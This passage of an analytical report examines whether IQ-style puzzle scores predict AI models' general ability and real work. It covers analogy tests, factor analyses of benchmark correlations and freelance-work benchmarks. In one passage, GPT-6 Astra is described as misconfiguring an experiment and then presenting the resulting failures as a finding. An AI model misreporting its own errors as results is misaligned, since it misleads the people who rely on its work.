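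This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the analogies. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because plain GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step first. Some of the improvement may have come from that reasoning. The version with code also answered only 120 problems, so a real gap of several points could have gone unnoticed.

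Two of Lewis and Mitchell's results also fit poorly with the counting explanation. First, they had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given letter in a shuffled alphabet. A solver who can do this hardly needs to count when the last letter moves one place, though the models might still have made mistakes when one problem required several such steps. The second result, which Lewis and Mitchell published only after the reply, came from problems that require no counting, in which the solver fills a blank in the middle of a grid of digits.

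In their reply, Webb and colleagues add that mental processes linked in people need not be linked in artificial systems. This is a sensible defence of GPT-4, because a failure to count is then weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. But it undermines their earlier argument, which relied on correlations between people's scores.

### Later models on similar puzzles

Most of the later evidence on letter strings concerns fairly small or old models. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) gave Lewis and Mitchell's prompts to Meta's open model Llama-3.1 70B, and its accuracy fell as the alphabet moved further from the usual order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used the ordinary alphabet with two small open models. After two examples, they could largely solve problems in which a letter moves forwards, but had more trouble when it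 moves backwards. Given two backward examples, one of them, Google's Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

Larger models have done better on related tasks. A review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that reason at length before answering got 83 to 91 per cent of a benchmark's analogy questions right. Those were ordinary questions, so the scores don't show how the models would do on altered versions.

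In May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still relied on Lewis and Mitchell's figures for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those figures are a poor guide to current models, which routinely reason step by step and can often run code. With both, GPT-4 had already reached human level on the shuffled alphabet, so a current model would probably solve those problems easily.

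### Fresh puzzles from a generator

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose puzzles are generated by programs, which can produce far more of them than a researcher altering puzzles by hand. The test, DRE-Bench, has 36 tasks and more than 3,000 puzzles. In each puzzle, a model is given a few pairs of number grids. It has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid. In one task, the rule is that an object moves up. The generator can vary the distance from 1 to 30 cells without changing the rule, and a second program computes the correct answer.

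The tasks form four levels. From lowest to highest, they cover the size, number or shape of objects; moving, rotating and mirroring objects; sorting, categorising and planning; and simple physics such as gravity and reflection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eleven models. An answer with even one wrong cell counts as wrong.

| Model | Attributes | Space | Sequences | Physics |
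|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 23 | 22 | 11 |
| o1 | 62 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 63 | 36 | 1 |

The models perform similarly on the easiest level but very differently on the next, so an IQ test of easy puzzles would have hidden most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may lack genuine fluid intelligence if its score falls as puzzles of one type get more complex. Most of the models failed, for example, once a plan needed two steps. But people who know how to multiply also make more mistakes with longer numbers. The main results include no human group, so they don't show whether people's scores would fall in the same way. The physics level is also an odd measure of fluid intelligence, since its puzzles require some knowledge of physics. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones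 may no longer score near zero on physics.

The results for direction are more convincing, because changing the direction doesn't change a puzzle's rule or complexity. Claude 3.7 was right 82 per cent of the time when an object moved up and 95 per cent when it moved down, but only 48 per cent when it moved left and 44 per cent when it moved right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 48 per cent on one axis of symmetry and zero on the other. People generally treat these directions as equivalent. Direction may have mattered to the models because they received the grids as rows of numbers. When an object moves down, it keeps its place within each row, so the model can copy the same numbers into a lower row. When it moves sideways, the contents of every row it occupies change.

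*Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, examines why models fail similar grid puzzles from a test called ARC. It identifies three causes: models are poor at combining skills, they are unfamiliar with abstract input formats, and they produce answers from left to right. These causes have different implications for work outside the test. A model that can't combine skills will struggle with many tasks, including most programming, but one that is only unfamiliar with grids of numbers may do well on ordinary text. The left-to-right problem is probably smaller in models that can work out the whole solution before writing the answer.

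### Right once or right every time

The simplest variation is to ask the same questions again. An IQ score doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in this respect. Suppose that model A has a 90 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, while model B always answers the same 90 per cent of questions correctly and fails the rest. Both average 90 per cent. If each question is asked four times, A will be right all four times on only about 66 per cent of the questions (0.9⁴), compared with 90 per cent for B. But A will be right at least once on nearly every question, while B will still be right on only 90 per cent.

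*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies this idea to different wordings of a question. It defines a "reliability gap" as the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, minus the share it gets right in all of them. This measure depends on the wordings meaning the same thing. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), human annotators agreed with an automatic check of meaning on 97 to 98 per cent of pairs. But if even 2 per cent of rewordings change the meaning, a perfect model that answers every question in ten wordings would appear to get at least one wording wrong on about 18 per cent of the questions.

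*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) combined repeated attempts with altered questions. Its benchmark, from Google, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. Most people would find the prompts easy. One, for example, asks for the number of coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. To pass a family under the strict rule, a model has to answer all four questions correctly in repeated attempts.

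Of the 18 models, the best five got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try. They passed every family when one success in four tries was enough. Under the strict rule, they passed between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent of families, with an average of 86 per cent. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), suggested that making models larger does not seem to close such gaps.

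If passing a family takes 16 correct answers (four questions, four attempts each) and mistakes are scattered at random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time should pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61 per cent, of the families. The best models passed 86 per cent, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, which makes these models more like model B than model A. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can compound until a model fails most tasks with many steps. That is true for scattered mistakes, but a model with concentrated ones could complete a long task that avoids its weak areas and fail a short one that includes them.

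Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, partly because more than half the prompts include an image. Most often, a model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles that 30 adults also took, likewise found that models' most common error was misreading the image. A model can make such errors and still reason very well. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, while models can still fail tasks that people find simple.

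Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person. The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and it does not measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. It also does not test whether models have overcome the trouble with altered analogies, because its analogy category contains no questions.

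### An altered puzzle is still a puzzle

People also do worse on unfamiliar forms. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people's scores dropped substantially when a letter-string problem combined a symbol alphabet with a twist. In the reply by Webb and colleagues, people did worse when letters moved two places instead of one. Psychologists use such results to learn what makes a problem hard, and it would be unfair to treat every fall in a model's score as proof that it cannot reason. Only a fall much larger than people's, like the one when the blank was moved, is evidence of that.

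Even if a model's score holds when the questions are changed, the model may reach its answers differently from people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) uses digit matrices to discuss how researchers could investigate this, for example by checking whether a model's internal representations encode the relations in the puzzle. Knowing this would help researchers predict where the model might fail.

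A model that solves every version of a letter-string problem has shown only that it is good at letter-string problems. Shuffling the alphabet makes the problem less like the training data, but doesn't make it more like drafting a contract. The 2018 networks failed on colours and sizes outside their training range, but even success would have shown only that they were good at matrix puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell say only that standard benchmarks might not predict performance on real tasks well when models lack robustness.

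Relying on familiar forms also matters less when the work is familiar. A language model's training data probably includes thousands of residential leases but few alphabets that start with x y l k. The model could fail a puzzle that uses such an alphabet and still draft a good lease, but it could also make serious mistakes in a contract with an unusual structure.

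## Whether abilities go together in machines as they do in people

A model's score on letter strings or matrix puzzles could still help predict how well it writes contracts if models that do better on the puzzles also tend to write better contracts. Psychologists rely on this kind of correlation when they use a few puzzles to estimate a child's vocabulary. A short IQ test can indicate an AI system's wider ability only if abilities correlate across AI systems too, and researchers have now measured such correlations across thousands of language models.

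The uneven profiles of single models don't settle whether abilities go together, because a correlation depends on how models compare with one another on each ability. Suppose every model scored exactly 40 points lower on pictures than on text. Each would have an uneven profile that hardly any person has, much like GPT-4o's on the Wechsler scale, but the two scores would still correlate perfectly across models.

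### From a table of correlations to a general factor

The best-known study of this question is by Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, who compared 591 models on 12 tests. Three of the tests are enough to show how the method works. One asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, one consists of arithmetic word problems, and one combines questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics. Their correlations across the models were:

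| | Everyday situations | Word problems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 |

Suppose that a single factor is all these tests have in common. The correlation between any two of them then equals the product of their factor loadings. Writing E, W and M for the three loadings, this gives

E × W = 0.58, E × M = 0.61, W × M = 0.80

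Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives E² = 0.58 × 0.61 / 0.80 = 0.44, so E is 0.67. The same method gives 0.87 for W and 0.92 for M.

The square of a test's loading is the proportion of the variance in models' scores on that test that the factor explains. Here the squares are 0.44, 0.76 and 0.84, which average 0.68, so researchers would report that the factor explains 68 per cent of the variance. In Ilić and Gignac's full analysis, the 12 squared loadings add up to 7.87, an average of 65.6 per cent. With 12 tests there are far more correlations than loadings, so no set of loadings reproduces the table exactly. The size of the mismatch helps to show whether one factor is enough.

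Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to one test. Its percentages are therefore higher. In the table above, the first component accounts for 78 per cent of the variance, while the factor accounts for 68 per cent. The first component's share also can't fall to zero, because it would be a third even if three tests were completely unrelated.

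### Stronger correlations than among people

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the first study of this kind, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues. The 2023 study covered 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and Burnell's group extracted three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which the group attributed to the small sample.

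Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They started with 3,862 on a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.35 to 0.99. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among people. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance among the models, while among people it accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

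Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and language models don't get tired, so there was little noise to lower the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial puzzles, memory tasks or measures of speed, and similar tests correlate more strongly. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales are also similar to each other, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 among people.

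The mix of models probably also strengthened the correlations between tests. Scores on the US history test had a standard deviation of 31 points and were more bunched towards the two ends than evenly spread scores would be. That suggests one group of models scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing and another scored near the top. If half the models guess on two tests and the other half do well on both, the tests will correlate strongly even if their scores are unrelated within each half. The two history tests correlated at 0.97. Human samples, by contrast, contain few people who can't cope with multiple-choice questions at all.

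Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to form the groups that psychologists find in people, with separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, and they found only one group beneath the general factor, which combined reading with knowledge. Hou and colleagues' experiments with 54 models also gave little support for applying human divisions of ability to machines.

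It is also unclear whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac's earlier definition of intelligence requires tasks that are new to the test taker, but these tests covered school mathematics, law and history, all of which appear in the training text. The factor might mainly measure how much of that text a model has absorbed. This matters most when choosing a model for unusual work. A factor of achievement could predict very well how models handle ordinary tax questions, but be much less useful for predicting how they handle a problem nobody has written about.

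Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the published results of 156 models on ten harder benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for a test of graduate-level science. The factor extends some way beyond exams, because two benchmarks that give AI agents long tasks instead of questions also loaded on it, at 0.83 for working at a computer's command line and 0.82 for dealing with simulated customers.

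In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions instead of total scores, using more than 4,000 models from a later version of the public leaderboard. They tested how well different factor structures predicted held-back answers. They measured the chance that a structure ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. A single general factor reached 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95.

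Six separate factors with no general factor also reached 0.95, although they described the correlations between benchmarks less well. So if you already know how a model does on other questions from the same benchmark, its general standing adds almost nothing. The general factor is useful when you have no results from the area you care about, as is usually the case for someone reading an IQ score.

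### Why the scores rise together

In a sample of schoolchildren aged 6 to 16, vocabulary would correlate very strongly with arithmetic and fairly strongly with shoe size, because all three increase with age. IQ tests remove this effect by scoring each child against others of the same age. Release date plays a similar role for language models, since later models are better at nearly everything.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made the equivalent correction for release date. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component of 19 models' scores accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. Krakauer then replaced each score with the difference between it and the score expected for the model's release date. The first component still accounted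 for 77 per cent of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so models that were good for their time on one benchmark were usually good for their time on the others.

Model size is the other obvious common cause. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the gain in the general factor came below 10 billion parameters. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of size, and Hardy and colleagues link about 40 per cent of the variance in leaderboard scores to size.

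Kearns argues that the general factor is little more than a proxy for model size. He analysed 4,395 models' scores on 19 groups of questions, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities, plus error, produce the scores. In this analysis no single factor dominated, and three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variance.

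Separating out size probably did not have this effect. Kearns both added size to the analysis and transformed the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens out near guessing and near a perfect score. The transformation alone gave almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The three factors also still correlated with size.

A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more convincing. The average correlation between the 19 groups of questions was 0.64 before any correction, and 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each score the score expected for a model of that size. Size therefore explains a good part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the correlation between different mental tests in people.

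Kearns also tried to predict how the best models would do on a group of questions left out of the analysis. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.473 |
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.156 |

Kearns presents the last line as an improvement on the second. It was better on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it comes from one group of questions, about the order of events. The gap to the first line matters more, because Kearns's capabilities beat size alone on all 19 groups. If the general factor reflected only a model's size, the model's other scores would not have helped so much.

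Shared training data is a third possible explanation. Krakauer points out that nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. But text common to every model can't by itself explain the correlation, which depends on some models scoring higher than others. Differences in the amount or quality of the text could explain it, and so could deliberate preparation for the tests. Developers know which benchmarks people look at, and a company that prepares its model for one of them will probably prepare it for the rest. None of these analyses measures how much this contributes.

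These explanations can all be partly true, and greater size or better data may raise scores by giving a model some ability it uses in every task. A test score predicts a model's other abilities only if the cause still applies to that model. If scores rise together because all developers train their models in much the same way, a score will be a misleading guide to the first model trained differently, such as one trained almost entirely on puzzles.

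Many leaderboard entries are variants of a few original models, a problem that Hardy and colleagues also note, so 4,000 entries carry much less information than 4,000 people would.

### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer thinks that the general factor has already passed its peak. The evidence is a comparison of four periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
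|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers at first all trained ever larger models on ever more text, so every ability improved together. Later they began to specialise, building models that reason at length, use tools or concentrate on programming.

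The figure of 64 per cent comes from only four models, which is too few to support any conclusion. To see what chance can produce, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64 per cent or more. Four models would give such results more often. The result for the last period is therefore compatible with either a strong general factor or none. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for the test and calls the result descriptive.

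The drop between the two middle periods is based on better data. With a fifth benchmark added and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, and a general factor was clearly present in both periods. Specialisation could explain the drop, but so could rising scores on the benchmarks, which averaged 59 per cent in the first of these periods and 80 per cent in the second. As models approach a perfect score, they differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers correlations. Range restriction lowers correlations in hiring studies in the same way.

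When Krakauer pooled the models from all four periods, the first component always explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75 per cent across 156 models on mostly harder benchmarks, which also does not suggest that the first component's share has collapsed.

Krakauer's further evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor is mostly a result of arithmetic. After the first component was removed, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which would suggest that models better at one ability tend to be worse at another. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks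 must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces an average correlation of about −1/4, whatever the models are like.

The pattern within these leftovers may still be real. Competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively related (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). With only 19 models, though, this is weak evidence that some models are better at hard reasoning and others at routine execution.

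### Are the same questions hard?

Two groups can each have a general factor and still find different questions difficult, so the same total score can mean different things in each group. A person who solves 30 of 35 matrix puzzles has most likely missed some of the hardest, which gives the examiner a fair idea of what that person can do. If different puzzles are hard for a model, a model with the same score could have failed puzzles that almost everyone solves.

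In Webb and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 and the students tended to struggle with the same types of problem, though less consistently on digit matrices than on letter strings. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten newer models with 11 people on two neuropsychological tests. In the first, the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box that can't contain one. In the second, the test taker sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. The tests came in ten versions, some easy and some hard, some in words and some in pictures.

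People largely agreed on which versions were harder, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people's rankings. Gemini 3 Pro matched the human ranking just as closely (0.79), and GPT-5 nearly did (0.72). The other eight models either showed almost no agreement with people or did relatively better where people did worse.

Much of this comes from trouble with images. On the easy search task, Grok 4 Fast scored a perfect 1.00 with text but 0.03 with images. In most of its turns with images, it chose a position that had no box. People averaged 0.93 with text and 0.96 with images. The two models that agreed with people also handled images best, so better vision might bring other models closer to the human order.

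People and models also failed for different reasons. All the people blamed their mistakes in the search task on forgetting which boxes they had opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a list of their moves. The models always had that list, yet several still reopened boxes they had just found empty. A low score on this task therefore indicates poor memory in the people but not in the models.

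### The loading nobody can read off a benchmark

A strong general factor among AI benchmarks does not show that an IQ test measures that factor. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, Krakauer's five benchmarks and the ten that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed included no matrix puzzles. What a model's score on Mensa Norway's matrix puzzles indicates about its other abilities depends on how strongly those puzzles load on the general factor among models. Matrix puzzles load highly on the general factor among people, but that does not establish that they do among models.

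If two tests share only the general factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on it. The command-line benchmark has a loading of 0.83, so an IQ test with a loading of 0.9 would correlate with it at about 0.75. A model two standard deviations above average on the IQ test should then be about 1.5 above average on the benchmark. If the IQ test's loading were 0.1, the correlation would be 0.08 and the same model should be less than 0.2 standard deviations above average on the benchmark, so its IQ score would be nearly useless for choosing an agent.

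Haznitrama and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They gave ten models 140 matrix puzzles in Raven's format, presented as images, and compared each model's score with its average on 11 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.09. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49 per cent of the puzzles, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 40 per cent and GPT-5 with 28 per cent. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

With only ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.68 by the usual formula. The puzzles also came from RAVEN, the collection whose wrong answers can give away the right one. The format made a large difference too. Grok 4 Fast got 69 per cent right on a multiple-choice version written in letters, digits and symbols but only 10 per cent on the images. A matrix test may therefore have a different loading when it is presented as text than when it is presented as images.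 Newer models are better at interpreting images, so the figure for images may already have changed.

In the same study, the models' average across all three neuropsychological tests correlated 0.86 with their benchmark average. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as evidence that their test battery predicts general capability. But it doesn't show that the matrix puzzles alone do, because scores on the search task with images ranged from 0 to 1 and probably did much to determine which models had the highest averages. The matrix puzzles with images did correlate strongly (0.87) with ARC-AGI 2, a set of grid puzzles for AI systems, but only six models had scores on both. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which was far ahead on ARC-AGI 2, the correlation is about 0.65.

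There is some reason to expect IQ questions in words to have a higher loading on the general factor. Abdelkarim and colleagues found higher IQ scores in larger models, and size also explains part of the general factor. But two scores that share a cause can still correlate weakly. If an IQ test and a benchmark each correlate 0.6 with size and have nothing else in common, they correlate 0.36 with each other.

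Measuring the loading would not be difficult. A researcher could give the same unpublished IQ test, in words and in pictures, to about a hundred clearly different models that already have benchmark results. The researcher could then calculate the loading across all the models, and again among models of similar size and release date. The test would need harder questions than those on Tracking AI, where the strongest models already score at or near the maximum.

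## Whether test scores predict performance in real work

Even if matrix puzzles loaded highly on the general factor among AI models, that would show only that scores on them correlate with scores on other tests. A law firm choosing a model needs to know whether it will draft good contracts. Psychologists have compared employees' test scores directly with their performance at work, but there appears to be no published study that does this with the IQ scores of AI models. However, researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do real jobs, and for a few models those results can be compared with a test score.

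### What an IQ test leaves out

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a real freelance job that AI systems have attempted. The client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs of the site and some measurements. The job was to produce an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. The table shows how a job like this can differ from a matrix puzzle test.

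| Feature of work | Floor plan and bathroom | Matrix puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | The client's taste may be only partly in the brief | Every question has one right answer |
| Long tasks | Drawing and modelling can take days | Mensa Norway allows 43 seconds a puzzle |
| Missing information | A measurement may be absent or contradict the plan | The grid contains everything needed |
| Memory across days | Monday's decision affects Thursday's drawing | Each puzzle stands alone |
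| Other people | The client and the builder may disagree | Nobody else is involved |
| Costly errors | A misplaced wall can waste an order of tiles | A mistake loses one mark |

A matrix test leaves out all six. A Wechsler battery includes a little of two of them, because it has questions about social situations and requires people to remember things, though only for a few seconds or minutes.

These gaps matter less when people take the test, because employees face all six difficulties in their jobs. The correlation between their test scores and their job performance therefore already reflects how well high scorers cope with those difficulties, but nobody has measured that correlation for AI models.

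Task length may matter less than the table suggests. The Center for AI Safety compared AI systems' success rates on freelance projects with the time each project had taken a professional, and found that the systems did not do worse on longer projects. They could take minutes to finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Among programming tasks, however, longer ones do tend to be harder for AI.

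### Measuring AI at work

The bathroom job comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. The index has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, according to *Remote Labor Index* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with tools, has to complete each project alone. Human evaluators compare the result with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

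The best automation rate was 2.5 per cent when the index came out, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised it to 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for November: 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this improvement came from better working conditions. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The same model would probably have done worse without this help. An IQ score can't measure how much a model gains from such a set-up.

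A low automation rate does not mean that a model is less able than a person with the same IQ. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Few of them could have done most of the others' work, and a clever newcomer to 3D modelling would also fail at the bathroom job. But the newcomer could take a course and become competent in a few months, and IQ helps predict how quickly a person will learn. A deployed model may still make the same mistake after a hundred similar jobs.

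Other measures of work give very different figures. In GDPval, a test from OpenAI, professionals compare an AI's output with an expert's on work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and spreadsheets. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the experts in about 71 per cent of comparisons. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 per cent. A newer model, Opus 5.5, scores 73.5 per cent in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, more than three times its rate on the Remote Labor Index.

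These gaps arise largely because the measures cover different kinds of work. GDPval and Mercor's tasks mostly involve documents and calculations, which language models handle well, while many freelance projects require video, sound or 3D models. So a forecast that is exactly right about a model's performance on one of these measures could be badly wrong about its performance on another.

All three measures are also easier than a job in some respects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. For example, an agent could complete every project on the Remote Labor Index without showing that it can remember a client from one month to the next.

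Epoch AI tried to test models on something closer to ordinary employment by giving six of them 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Every output would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

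The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. To catch such a mistake, a model has to doubt its own results, which it doesn't need to do to solve a matrix puzzle.

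AI could in principle do the tasks in this experiment. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and none of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's own ranking of general capability, met the standard for employees.

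### Test scores beside work results

At least three models have both a score on Mensa Norway's test and an automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro scores 147 on Mensa Norway AI intelligence ranking* gives IQ scores of 141 for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of GPT-5.2, and 137 for xAI's Grok 4. The automation rates were 1.25 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.50 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 2.08 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 therefore had the lowest IQ score of the three but a higher automation rate than Gemini 3 Pro.

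This comparison can't establish much. On Tracking AI's scale, a difference of four IQ points corresponds to little more than one puzzle. The automation rates correspond to 3, 6 and 5 projects out of 240, so a few lucky or unlucky judgements could have changed the order. The models may also have run with different settings in the two tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more models. Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks. Its values look like high IQ scores, but it has no norming sample of people and is not an IQ test. If such a broad index failed to predict work, there would be little hope for 35 matrix puzzles. The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 comparison of automation rates includes seven models that also have an index value:

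| Model | Release | Capabilities index | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 2.08% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 2.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. For n models, it is

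ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two orderings. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are each one place out, and so are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The sum of d² is therefore 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/336 = 0.93. That is a far higher correlation than any estimate for people's test scores and job performance.

But release date predicts the automation rates slightly better. Ordering the models by date puts only Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro out of place, which gives ρ = 0.96. The index also correlates 0.96 with release date. A partial correlation shows what the index adds once the date is known. With the correlations written to four decimal places, it is

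(0.9286 − 0.9643 × 0.9643) / (1 − 0.9643²) ≈ −0.02

Among these seven models, release dates alone predict the order of the work results as well as release dates and the index together.

Seven models are too few to prove that the index adds nothing. Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes most of the effect of date, but leaves very small groups. The three models released between November 2025 and February 2026 rank in the same order on both measures, so their correlation is 1. For the three from April to June 2026, the correlation is 0.5, because GPT-5.5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 on the index and behind it on the work measure. Three models in random order would reach 0.5 or more half the time. The newest three models also used the improved set-up with the second agent, so part of the apparent effect of date comes from better tools.

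Later results are more favourable to the index. Mantell and Stewart report that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it in October 2026, and their automation rates are within a percentage point of each other. Fable 5.2 later scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to Hinchcliffe, and had twice its automation rate. A broad index probably does give some information about how well contemporary models do real work, though the evidence is still limited.

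An overall score can also lead a company to choose the wrong model for a particular job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

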